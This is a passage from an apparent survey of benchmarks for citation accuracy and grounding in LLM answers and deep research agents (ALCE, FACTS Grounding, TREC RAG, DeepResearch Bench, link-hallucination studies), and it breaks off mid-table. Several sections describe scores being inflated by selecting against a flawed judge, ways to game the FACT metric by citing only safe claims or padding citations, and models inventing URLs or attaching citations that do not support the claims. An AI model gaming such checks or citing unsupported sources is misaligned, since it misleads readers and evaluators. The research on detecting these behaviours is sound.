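Gao and colleagues also tested ChatGPT with summaries in place of the full passages. The summaries were about a sixth as long, so ten would fit in the prompt. On ASQA, correctness rose from 40.4 to 43.3, but citation recall fell from 73.6 to 68.9 and citation precision from 72.5 to 61.8. They attribute the weaker citations to details lost in summarising, which is also a risk for deep research agents that write from condensed notes.

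### Choosing answers with the metric itself

For the "best of four" row in the table, ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question, and the software kept the one with the highest citation recall according to TRUE. On ASQA, this raised average citation recall from 73.6 to 84.8.

Some of the increase is an artefact. An answer can come out on top because its citations are better or because TRUE happened to err in its favour, and choosing the highest score selects for both. To see how much of the improvement was real, Gao and colleagues had people judge the citations on a sample of 100 examples:

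| | One answer | Best of four | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, judged by TRUE | 75.3 | 83.9 | 8.6 |
| ASQA, judged by people | 74.7 | 79.3 | 4.6 |
| ELI5, judged by TRUE | 52.8 | 63.0 | 10.2 |
| ELI5, judged by people | 50.8 | 59.7 | 8.9 |

Human judges found an improvement on both datasets, but on ASQA it was only about half as large as the metric indicated. Before the selection, TRUE and the human judges had given almost the same average score. A model judge can therefore score ordinary answers accurately but overrate answers that a developer used it to select. The sample is small, so the exact proportions are uncertain. Correctness fell slightly on both datasets after the selection.

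Training a model against a judge is a much stronger form of optimisation than picking one of four answers, since training can change how the model writes across thousands of examples. As a precaution, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FineRef*, trained with one judge and scored with another. They taught small open models to write a cited answer, label the errors in its citations, then write a corrected version. AlignScore, a model that differs from TRUE in design and training data, supplied the labels for unsupported sentences and the citation part of the reward.

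They also trained the models to recognise citations that support the sentence but have nothing to do with the question. ALCE's precision score can't detect this error, because it never compares a passage with the question.

Their best model, with 7 billion parameters, had a citation F1 of 84.9 on ASQA and 76.3 on ELI5. Its correctness was 43.1 and 21.4, so it didn't get its citation scores by leaving things out. An earlier training method, CaLF, had already reached a citation F1 of 81.5 and 73.1 with the same base model. Peng and colleagues list GPT-4 at 71.9 and 46.9, but these figures match the 2023 results and are for a version of GPT-4 from June of that year, so we can't infer much from them about how the small model would do against current large ones.

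Using a separate judge for training prevents a model from learning TRUE's particular mistakes directly. The model can still learn mistakes that TRUE and AlignScore share, and they probably share some because both were trained for much the same task. Part of the improvement is also specific to the dataset. When Peng and colleagues trained the model on ASQA and tested it on ELI5, its citation F1 was 59.1 instead of 76.3, though still well above the 2023 models.

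They also report a measure that ALCE doesn't include, which counts correct answers only if they appear in the retrieved passages. By this measure, the model's correctness on ASQA drops from 43.1 to 36.5. The other 6.6 points presumably come from the model's memory.

### FACTS Grounding: one verdict on the whole answer

FACTS Grounding, from Google, gives the system a document, a request, and an instruction to answer only from that document. The system doesn't have to search for sources or cite them. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 examples. Of these, 860 are public, and the other 859 are kept private to make it harder for developers to tune their models to the test. The documents average 2,500 tokens, and the longest has 32,000, or roughly 20,000 words. According to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024), about half of the documents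 concern medicine or law, and the rest cover technology, finance and retail. The requests include finding facts, summarising, and comparing concepts, but not mathematics or complex reasoning.

In FACTS Grounding, an LLM judge gives each response a single verdict. A response passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support, so one unsupported detail fails the whole response, even if the detail is true. An answer with nine supported sentences and one unsupported one would get a recall of 0.9 in ALCE but fail FACTS Grounding. If each sentence had a 97% chance of being supported, independently of the others, about 74% of ten-sentence answers would pass.

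A rule like this rewards short, vague answers. Asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, a model could write "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue", which the document fully supports. To prevent this, the judges also disqualify responses that don't adequately address the request. In the first version of the benchmark, all three judges had to agree to disqualify a response. Disqualification lowered the scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

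FACTS Grounding's check for inadequate responses serves the same purpose as ALCE's correctness score, but doesn't use a reference answer. Because the judges disqualify only clearly inadequate responses, one that omits an important point from the document may still pass.

The three original judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jacovi and colleagues used models from three companies because models tend to rate their own output higher, in this case by 3.23% on average. The final score is the average of the three judges' pass rates, with no vote on whether each response is grounded. These rates can differ widely. On the public examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 69% of the responses from OpenAI's o1-preview, while GPT-4o passed 50%.

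The wording of the judge's instructions matters at least as much as the choice of judge. Jacovi and colleagues tested seven prompts on responses that people had already labelled. When the prompt asked only for an overall verdict, GPT-4o passed 94% of the responses people had labelled ungrounded. When the prompt told it to check each sentence and quote the supporting text, it passed 32% of them, but it also wrongly failed 17% of the grounded responses, up from 1%.

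### Stricter judges in the second version

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same examples for the second version of FACTS Grounding but revises the prompt and replaces the three judges with two newer ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Google DeepMind's *Evals* page lists this version as the replacement for the original.

The change lowered the scores considerably. Cheng and colleagues tested possible judges on 320 responses, 79% of which people had marked as grounded. Their published error rates imply that the three original judges, with the original prompt, passed about 86% of these responses on average, while the two new judges with the new prompt passed about 70%. The new judges catch more of the ungrounded responses but also fail more of the grounded ones. On responses like these, the first version would overstate the human pass rate by about seven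 points, and the second would understate it by about eight.

Scores for actual models show a similar gap. *FACTS Grounding*, a page on the benchmark-tracking site LLM Stats, lists Gemini 2.5 Flash at 85.3%, apparently on the first version. The model scored 69.9% on the second version. The drop in the top score from 83.6% in December 2024 to 74.2% a year later therefore doesn't mean that models had become worse at keeping to a document.

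The second version is one of four tests in the larger set that Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) announced that December. The others cover questions answered from memory, questions that require a web search, and questions about images. The overall FACTS Score is the average of the four. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Grounding | Search | FACTS Score |
|---|---|---|---|
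| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.9 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 60.0 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 77.7 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 83.8 | 68.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 73.2 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 62.4 | 49.4 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 74.8 | 52.0 |

These are the latest scores in Google DeepMind's own announcements, and all the models date from 2025. In March 2026 the newsletter writer Doroshenko reported that GPT-5.2 led the grounding leaderboard on Kaggle, the platform that runs the tests, with 76.17%. These scores have a margin of error of about two points, so GPT-5.2's score would be at most a small improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

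The judges come from two of the companies whose models they rank, and they no longer include an Anthropic model. This may have lowered the scores of Anthropic's models. But a preference of about three points for models from the judge's own company, as in the first version, would explain only part of the 12-point gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.1 also scored poorly, even though GPT-5 was one of the judges.

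The search test measures only answer accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest FACTS Score mainly because of its search and memory results, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on grounding. Someone choosing a model to summarise contracts would learn more from the grounding score than from the overall score.

o3 answered three-quarters of the search questions correctly and had the highest citation precision on BrowseComp-Plus, yet barely a third of its responses passed the grounding test. A model can be good at finding the right document and still add details that the document lacks. However, some of the failures may be disqualifications for not addressing the request, since the published score doesn't separate these from unsupported claims.

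## Support judged by people: the TREC retrieval-augmented generation track

Gao and colleagues checked ALCE's judge against human verdicts, and Jacovi and colleagues did the same for FACTS Grounding. Both used human judgment as the standard, but two careful readers can disagree about whether a page supports a sentence. The retrieval-augmented generation track at TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems, is useful for studying this problem because trained assessors and a language model graded the same citations. The track's grading scale follows an earlier audit of commercial search engines.

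### The 2023 audit of search engines

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) put 1,450 queries to each of four AI search engines. The queries ranged from past Google searches to essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. For each answer, crowd workers rated how fluent and useful it was, removed any sentences that needed no source, and then checked the rest against the cited pages. The workers removed few sentences because Liu and colleagues wanted a source for every statement about the world, even obvious ones such as "The Pope is Catholic".

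For citation recall, the workers applied the "according to this source" test to all of a sentence's citations together. For citation precision, they gave each citation one of three labels:

- **Full support:** the page backs everything in the sentence.
- **Partial support:** the page backs some of the sentence, but the rest is missing or contradicted.
- **No support:** the page backs none of it.

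A citation that fully supports its sentence counts towards precision. One that partially supports it counts only if the sentence's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. As in ALCE, two pages that each support half of a sentence both count, but if one were irrelevant, neither would count.

| Engine | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) | Usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
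| perplexity.ai | 68.7 | 72.7 | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 | 4.48 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 | 4.34 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5 | 74.5 | 4.50 |

YouChat pulls the average recall down a long way. The other three engines average 65%.

Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and how useful the engines seemed, with the most precise engine seeming the least useful and the least precise seeming the most useful. The four engine averages in the table give the same figure, so it seems to rest on only four data points. Still, they found a plausible mechanism. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution from its sources, so its response was supported by those pages but didn't answer the question.

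These products have changed greatly since early 2023, but the three labels are still used. In the audit, three workers judged each of 250 answers, and any two of them gave the same verdict on a citation 82% of the time.

### One citation per sentence

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference. In each track, research groups run their systems on a shared set of questions and submit the output, called a run, for NIST's assessors to grade. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes how this grading worked for citations.

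The questions came from recent Bing searches that called for long answers, such as "how taylor swift's age affects her relationships". Systems answered from a collection of 113.5 million web passages, most of them 500 to 1,000 characters long, and could attach up to 20 citations to each sentence. Some groups searched the collection themselves, while others used passages the organisers supplied. The organisers selected 45 runs for the support evaluation, and the assessors completed 36 questions, making 10,907 judgements.

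Even so, the budget covered judging only the first citation of each sentence. Thakur and colleagues preferred a wider range of questions to having every citation judged on fewer questions.

ALCE joins the passages a sentence cites, so it finds full support for the Harrison sentence that takes his birth date from passage A and the album's release date from passage B. A TREC assessor sees only passage A and must mark the sentence as partially supported. A system that combines sources within a sentence therefore tends to score worse than one that takes each sentence from a single passage. A system could also follow one good citation with 19 irrelevant ones without lowering its score.

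### Weighted precision and recall

In the TREC evaluation, full support scores 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. Weighted precision is the sum of these scores divided by the number of judged citations. Weighted recall divides the same sum by the number of sentences, including those without a citation.

Thakur and colleagues give an example with three sentences:

| Sentence | First citation | Verdict | Weight |
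|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passage 1 | Partial support | 0.5 |
| 2 | Passage 2 | Full support | 1 |
| 3 | None | No support | 0 |

> Weighted precision = (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75
>
> Weighted recall = (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5

The organisers describe precision as a penalty for citing too much and recall as a penalty for citing too little. But with only one judged citation per sentence, extra citations can't lower precision. The two scores differ only when some sentences have no citation, and many runs had identical precision and recall. One of the organisers' own runs, a GPT-4o baseline, had a precision of 0.654 and a recall of 0.401 because it left many sentences uncited.

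Giving half credit for partial support avoids the all-or-nothing judgments of ALCE and FACTS Grounding, but makes the average harder to interpret. A score of 0.5 could come from an answer in which half the sentences are fully supported and the rest have no support. It could also come from one in which every sentence contains some unsupported detail, so the reader can't fully rely on any of them.

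### People and GPT-4o on the same citations

For 22 of the questions, the assessors worked without help, and GPT-4o separately labelled the same 6,742 sentence-passage pairs. It had to return a label with no explanation. The assessor and the model chose the same label for 56% of the pairs.

The table gives the percentage of pairs with each combination of labels. Thakur and colleagues discuss the main cells in their text, and the others can be calculated from their label counts.

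| Assessor's label | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 30.4 | 8.9 | 1.5 | 40.8 |
| Partial | 9.8 | 11.9 | 2.8 | 24.5 |
| None | 5.9 | 15.1 | 13.7 | 34.7 |
| Total | 46.1 | 35.9 | 18.0 | 100 |

GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors, giving the higher label in 31% of cases and the lower one in 13%. In most disagreements the labels were one step apart, and most often GPT-4o labeled a passage partial support and the assessor labeled it no support. In about 7% of cases, one chose full support and the other chose no support. If only full support counted, as in ALCE, they would agree on 74% of the pairs.

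Some of this agreement is due to chance. Two judges who assigned labels at random, in the proportions shown in the table, would agree 34% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The figures above give a kappa of about 0.33, which is modest.

Whether GPT-4o did badly depends on how often two assessors would agree, which Thakur and colleagues don't report for an ordinary sample. The 82% from the search engine audit suggests that people can do considerably better than 56%. But the audit used different annotators, who judged different answers against whole web pages, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

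### A second look at the disagreements

Thakur and colleagues had another person label 537 of the disagreements from scratch, about 15 from each of the 36 questions, to find out which judge was right. Assessors had judged 22 of the questions unaided. On the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label and could change it.

| Assessor's task | New judge matched assessor | New judge matched GPT-4o | Kappa with assessor | Kappa with GPT-4o |
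|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge unaided | 31% | 51% | −0.03 | 0.29 |
| Edit GPT-4o's label | 37% | 52% | 0.07 | 0.27 |

In both groups, the new judge agreed with the model more often than with the assessor. Thakur and colleagues take this as evidence that language models can be a reliable alternative to people for judging support.

That conclusion seems too strong. The sample leaves out every pair on which the assessor and GPT-4o agreed, so these kappas don't measure how well either of them agrees with the new judge in general. The judges also differed in strictness. On these pairs, the assessors chose "no support" 47% of the time, GPT-4o chose "partial support" for about half, and the new judge chose "full support" for half. A lenient person will agree with a lenient model more often than with a strict assessor, even if all three read equally carefully. The new judge also disagreed with GPT-4o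 on almost half of the pairs.

However, some of the assessors' verdicts were plainly wrong. One answer said that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The passage gave both ages, but the assessor marked it as providing no support. Thakur and colleagues found that assessors sometimes missed a fact in the middle or at the end of a passage. Assessors also sometimes marked full support when the passage contained none, perhaps because they already knew the fact.

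GPT-4o made different mistakes. It confused related terms, such as police and security specialists. It sometimes overlooked a detail at the end of a sentence and labeled the sentence fully supported, or labeled it partially supported when the passage only shared its theme.

Adding a second model may not catch these errors, because two models can share a tendency that leads them to make the same mistakes. On the same disagreements, Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, had a kappa with GPT-4o of 0.60 in the unaided group and 0.46 in the other. Its kappas with the assessors were below zero.

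### Why the rankings held up

Despite their disagreement over individual verdicts, GPT-4o and the assessors ranked the 45 runs in much the same order, with a Kendall's τ above 0.79. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of runs that the two judges put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.79 means that they agreed on the order of about nine pairs in ten.

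GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors on the unaided questions, where its labels had an average weight of 0.64 and theirs 0.53. If it had added the same 0.11 to every run's score, the ranking would have stayed the same.

Inconsistent verdicts have a limited effect on a run's average because they partly cancel out. Each run received about 150 verdicts on the unaided questions. If GPT-4o's disagreements with the assessors were independent of one another, they would typically move a run's average by only about 0.03 in either direction, on top of the general increase. The runs' precision scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.8, so a shift of that size would mostly change the order of runs with similar scores. The same four runs ranked highest under both judges, but in a different order.

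An error that favours one kind of answer doesn't cancel out in this way. For example, a model might rate its own text too highly. There is no obvious sign of that here, as the organisers' GPT-4o baseline ranked eighth for precision when the assessors judged it and eleventh when GPT-4o did.

A research group can therefore use GPT-4o to judge fairly well which of two systems cites better, provided the systems aren't too close. The 56% agreement on single verdicts is more relevant to someone checking one sentence in a medical report, who can't rely on averaging over many verdicts.

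### Showing people the model's label

On the 14 questions where assessors saw GPT-4o's label before judging, they kept it 72% of the time, 16 percentage points above the agreement on the questions they judged without seeing it.

One explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggestion. An assessor who is unsure whether a passage gives partial support or none may accept the label already on the screen. The disagreements fit this explanation. Cases in which GPT-4o chose partial support and the assessor chose none fell from 15.1% to about 8.5% of all pairs, but cases in which GPT-4o chose full support and the assessor chose none didn't fall (5.9% before, 6.3% after). Assessors seem to have accepted the model's borderline labels while still correcting what they saw as clear mistakes.

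But the label may also have helped the assessors. An assessor who missed a sentence at the end of a passage may look again after seeing the model's label of full support. Both effects raise agreement, but only the second makes the verdicts more accurate. Thakur and colleagues used different questions for the two conditions, so some of the increase could come from the questions. A cleaner test would give assessors the same pairs with the model's label, without it, and with a deliberately wrong one. For now, the 72% shouldn't count as independent confirmation of GPT-4o's judgement.

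### The 2025 edition

The next year's track moved closer to the work of deep research agents. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes questions several sentences long, called narratives. One asks how sport affects society, including athletes' pay, inclusion and business, and how equipment and training shape athletes. Answers could be up to 400 words long.

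Support was scored as before, with only the first citation judged. NIST's assessors covered 17 narratives, and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, replaced GPT-4o as the automatic judge. In the assessors' judgments, weighted precision ranged from below 0.1 to 0.84.

Upadhyay and colleagues describe the agreement between the two rankings as high and consider the model a reliable substitute for people at the level of whole runs. The same five runs had the highest precision under both judges. But the model was again more lenient than people with nearly every run, by varying amounts. One run's precision was 0.49 when judged by people and 0.80 when judged by the model, and its place in the published order, which follows weighted recall, rose from 17th to sixth.

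The track also measured what the answers contained. For each narrative, language models drafted a list of facts, the assessors corrected it, and they then checked which of the essential facts each answer fully stated. They did this by hand for 20 runs. These are four of them:

| Run | Essential facts stated | Weighted precision |
|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 0.37 |
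| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| no-llm-refined | 0.06 | 0.84 |

The run with the best support score in the track stated the fewest essential facts of the 20 runs. Its name suggests little or no rewriting by a language model. If so, it resembles the copied passages that scored so well for citation on ALCE. The four runs with the highest precision among the 20 were all in the bottom six for content.

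Part of the reason may be that a vague sentence is easy to support. In an example from the overview, a passage about college sport is rated as full support for the statement that the societal impact of sports is "multi-faceted" and includes pay, inclusion, culture and business. The same passage is rated as only partial support for a more specific sentence about Jackie Robinson breaking racial barriers and the inequality that persists. Another likely reason is the rule about first citations, which penalises a sentence that draws on several sources. The most informative run's precision of 0.36 may therefore understate how well all its citations together support it.

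### Partial, contradictory and irrelevant citations

The TREC scale has no label for a passage that contradicts the sentence. This matters because a reader should look for another source if the passage is irrelevant, but should doubt the sentence if the passage contradicts it. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, tested whether automatic judges can tell these cases apart.

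The CAQA benchmark starts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities, such as a film and its director. For each question, a program finds the facts that establish the answer. It then leaves them intact, deletes one, swaps in a different answer, or substitutes unrelated facts. ChatGPT writes a citation from the resulting facts, and the program's change determines whether the citation is labelled supportive, partially supportive, contradictory or irrelevant. This method produced 161,174 examples, including 23,963 for testing, without human annotators.

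Hu and colleagues tested 25 automatic evaluators. The table shows how well some of them recognised each type of citation, as F1 scores in percent.

| Evaluator | Supportive | Partial | Contradictory | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples in the prompt | 77.1 | 45.6 | 74.5 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4, a few examples | 79.4 | 52.0 | 72.8 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no examples | 54.4 | 4.9 | 13.0 | 1.7 |
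| Vicuna 7B, trained on CAQA | 93.7 | 90.7 | 94.0 | 90.6 |

Evaluators not trained on CAQA scored at most 52% on partial support, which they often misclassified as full support. In one example, an answer states that Heath Ledger plays Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*, but the cited text states only that he stars in the film. An evaluator can easily match the names and fail to detect that the role is missing.

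Hu and colleagues measured this leniency more directly on 200 partially supportive citations by breaking each answer into smaller facts. People found support for 58% of the facts, while GPT-4 found support for 84%, so it was too lenient, as GPT-4o was at TREC. Both models are older, and current ones may well do better.

Citations that support an answer only in combination were harder still to judge. GPT-4, given no examples, scored 68.5% overall when one citation was enough and 45.1% when the answer depended on a chain of facts from several citations. Thakur and colleagues mention informally that GPT-4o also judged better when it saw one passage at a time. Judging citations together is fairer to systems that combine sources, but it is harder for the automatic judge.

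The trained evaluators' high scores don't carry over well to real answers. Hu and colleagues labelled 215 ALCE examples by hand with the same four categories. A 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, trained on CAQA, scored 93% overall on CAQA but 38% on the ALCE examples. Training it further on a few of the ALCE examples raised the ALCE score to 52%. The model had probably learned a good deal about how the program edits facts and how ChatGPT phrases them, which doesn't help with citations from other systems.

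To check the automatic labels, people relabelled 300 test examples. The evaluators' scores under the two sets of labels had a correlation of 0.97. As with the TREC rankings, this mainly shows that either set would put the evaluators in a similar order. Individual labels can still be doubtful. In the example of a contradictory citation, the answer says that George Pal directed a production called *Puppetoons*, and the source says that Arnold Leibovit directed *The Puppetoon Movie* in 1987. These could be different productions, so both statements could be true.

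## Citations in long research reports: DeepResearch Bench

A deep research report can run to dozens of pages and cite more than a hundred web addresses. There is no gold evidence to compare it with, so *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) grades the quality of the report and the accuracy of its citations separately. Several later studies have reused its tasks to check things the original citation score misses.

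### The tasks and the quality score

DeepResearch Bench has 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. To choose the mix of topics, Du and colleagues started with 96,147 queries that people had put to a chatbot with web search, and had a language model pick out the 44,019 that called for deep research. Experts in each field then wrote the tasks.

An LLM judge grades the quality of each report, using a method called RACE. It considers how comprehensive, insightful and readable the report is, and how well it follows the instructions. For each task, the judge decides how much weight these four qualities deserve and writes detailed criteria for them. It then marks the report and a reference report on the same task:

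> RACE = 100 × report's marks / (report's marks + reference report's marks)

A report as good as the reference scores 50, and one that earns two-thirds of the reference's marks scores 40. The benchmark compares reports with a reference because judges tended to give every report high marks when they scored each one on its own.

In the original tests, the judge was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the reference reports came from Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research. The same agent then ranked first with 48.9, which is about what we'd expect from a system compared with its own earlier reports. The judge may also have favoured Google's writing style. If so, the effect was probably small, because the judge's average scores had a correlation of 0.995 with those from human experts, though this was based on only four agents.

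On individual pairs of reports, the judge's preference matched the experts' 71% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 68% of the time. This comparison may overstate the judge's reliability, because the 71% is measured against the average of three experts' scores, which is less noisy than one person's score. The experts graded only the Chinese tasks.

Software removes the citation formatting from a report before the judge sees it, because long or complicated citations can distort the scores. RACE therefore measures little or nothing about the citations.

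### How FACT checks the citations

The citations have their own procedure, called FACT:

1. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracts each cited statement together with the web address it cites. If several statements with the same address give exactly the same fact, it keeps one.
2. Software fetches the text of each page with a tool called Jina Reader.
3. The judge decides whether the page contains enough evidence for the statement.

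Citation accuracy is the share of these statement-address pairs that the judge finds supported. FACT calculates it for each report and averages across the 100 tasks, counting a report without citations as zero. The second score, effective citations, is the average number of supported pairs per report. On 100 pairs that people had labelled, the judge agreed with 96% of their "support" verdicts and 92% of their "not support" verdicts.

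The two scores can move in opposite directions. Suppose 27 of a report's 30 citations are supported. The report has 27 effective citations and an accuracy of 90%. If the agent adds 30 more citations and 18 of them are supported, effective citations rise to 45 but accuracy falls to 75%. The number of unsupported citations also rises, from three to 15.

FACT has no equivalent of citation recall. It ignores statements without a citation, so an agent can improve its citation accuracy by citing only its safest statements. The effective citations metric doesn't fix this, because a count of supported citations doesn't show how much of the report is uncited. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes another benchmark, ReportBench (2025), that also checks uncited statements against the web.

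The count also appears easy to inflate. FACT merges repeated facts only when they are cited to the same URL, so citing three supporting pages for one fact would count as three effective citations.

### Good reports with bad citations

These are some of the original results, from systems that Du and colleagues ran in April and May 2025:

| System | RACE | Citation accuracy (%) | Effective citations |
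|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.9 | 81.4 | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 47.0 | 78.0 | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 90.2 | 31.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 40.7 | 93.7 | 32.5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 40.2 | 39.4 | 8.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 28.5 | 94.0 | 9.8 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonar Reasoning Pro wrote reports of nearly equal quality, but the judge found support for 94% of Claude's citations and only 39% of Sonar's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the most accurate citations but wrote the lowest-rated reports. Based on the benchmark's averages, a Gemini report contained roughly 25 unsupported citations and a Perplexity Deep Research report about three.

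The Paper Notes summary *DeepResearch Bench* gives scores from a later version of the paper. The highest RACE score listed is 50.6, for an open-source LangChain agent that runs on GPT-5 and has a citation accuracy of 32.9%. Gemini's agent is second at 49.7, with a citation accuracy of 78.3% and 165 effective citations.

*DREAM* (2026) reports a more extreme case from tests of open-source agents on three sets of tasks, including the English half of DeepResearch Bench. The agent Smolagents Open Deep Research, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 69 out of 100 for reasoning and 64 for writing, but under 5 for citation integrity. It rarely attached its claims to specific sources.

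RACE scores, which don't include citation accuracy, have continued to rise. Machine Heart's *What Does DeepResearch Bench Measure?* reports that Nvidia's AI-Q agent ranked first with 55.95 when the company presented it at its 2026 conference. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) claim a score of 58.03 for their DuMate-DeepResearch, meaning it earned nearly 40% more marks than the reference reports.

Newer scores are also hard to compare with older ones because the judge has changed. The official judge switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google was about to retire, to GPT-5.5 on 11 May 2026, according to the project's GitHub page (Ayanami0730, *DeepResearch Bench*). In September, *Dr.Credit* (2026) used a third judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. FACTS Grounding scores fell when Google changed that benchmark's judges, and RACE scores may also change with the judge.

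### Addresses that never existed

A citation can fail before anyone checks whether it supports the claim, because the page isn't there. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested about 23,000 web addresses that ten systems cited in their DeepResearch Bench reports. If an address returned an error or didn't respond, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classed the address as stale if they found a copy and as hallucinated if they didn't.

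| System | Not working (%) | Hallucinated (%) | Stale (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5 | 13.3 | 5.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0.0 |

Stale and hallucinated addresses need different remedies. A stale address suggests that the system found a real page through an outdated search index, so a fresher index would help. GPT-4.1 had fewer broken links than OpenAI Deep Research, but none of GPT-4.1's broken links were in the archive, which suggests that the model made them up.

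The true hallucination rates could be higher or lower than those Rao and colleagues report. They describe their rates as lower bounds, partly because they left out pages that may only have been blocking automated visitors. But the archive is incomplete, and counting real pages missing from it as hallucinated makes the rates too high.

They also conclude that deep research agents invent URLs more often than models with a simple search tool (10.7% against 4.8%). But the comparison includes only two agents, and Gemini's accounts for almost all of the difference. OpenAI's agent invented URLs less often than most of the simpler systems.

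Broken links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker and let them correct their own answers to 435 expert-written questions. The share of links that the checker classed as broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the checker couldn't classify about a fifth of the links that GPT-5.1 and Claude cited afterwards, because of timeouts, paywalls and blocked access. The test also wouldn't detect a model replacing a dead link with a working one that doesn't support the sentence.

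### Working links that don't support the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, checked three things about each citation: whether the link works, whether the page is on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supports the facts in the claim. The consulting firm PwC, where they work, ran 14 models on 130 questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. An LLM judged relevance and support. These are some of the results, in percent:

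| Model | Link works | Relevant page | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

According to the judge, fewer than half of GPT-5.4's citations support the claims they are attached to. A reader who clicks on a few of the links may well trust the report anyway, because they lead to real pages about the right subject.

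These figures are much lower than most of the FACT scores from 2025, even though the models are newer. The difference is probably due more to the method than to the models. FACT has a language model decide which statement a citation belongs to. Onweller and colleagues use a fixed rule that applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it in that passage. If a writer states three facts and cites a page only for the last, the rule attaches the page to all three, and the first two may fail the citation check.

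The relevance judge received only the first 5,000 characters of a page, or very roughly two printed pages. If the support judge received the same extract, it would have missed any evidence further down the page.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls (searches and page reads) the agent could make. With a limit of two calls, 79% of GPT-5.4's citations led to pages that supported the claim. This fell to 46% with ten calls and 17% with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages.

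They think the models mix up facts when they have too many sources. That is plausible, since each extra source gives the model another chance to attach a fact to the wrong page. But agents that search more may also write longer passages between citations, and the rule would then assign more sentences to each citation. Some samples may also be small, since Claude's percentages at ten calls are what we'd get from only 39 citations. A useful follow-up would have people check which sentences each citation was meant to cover, at both the low and the high limit.

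### One-sided reports with accurate citations

FACT checks one statement at a time, so it can't detect cherry-picking. *DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, tests for one-sided answers with 168 questions on debated issues, and also uses 135 questions from experts. The researchers collected answers from the public websites of search engines and deep research agents in August 2025.

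Many of the debate questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", assume an answer. An LLM labels each statement in the response as for, against or neutral towards the view in the question. The response counts as one-sided if it has no statements for that view or none against it. A one-sided response counts as overconfident if its tone also gets the highest confidence rating, 5 out of 5.

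| System | One-sided (%) | Overconfident (%) | Citation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 54.7 | 15.2 | 79.1 |
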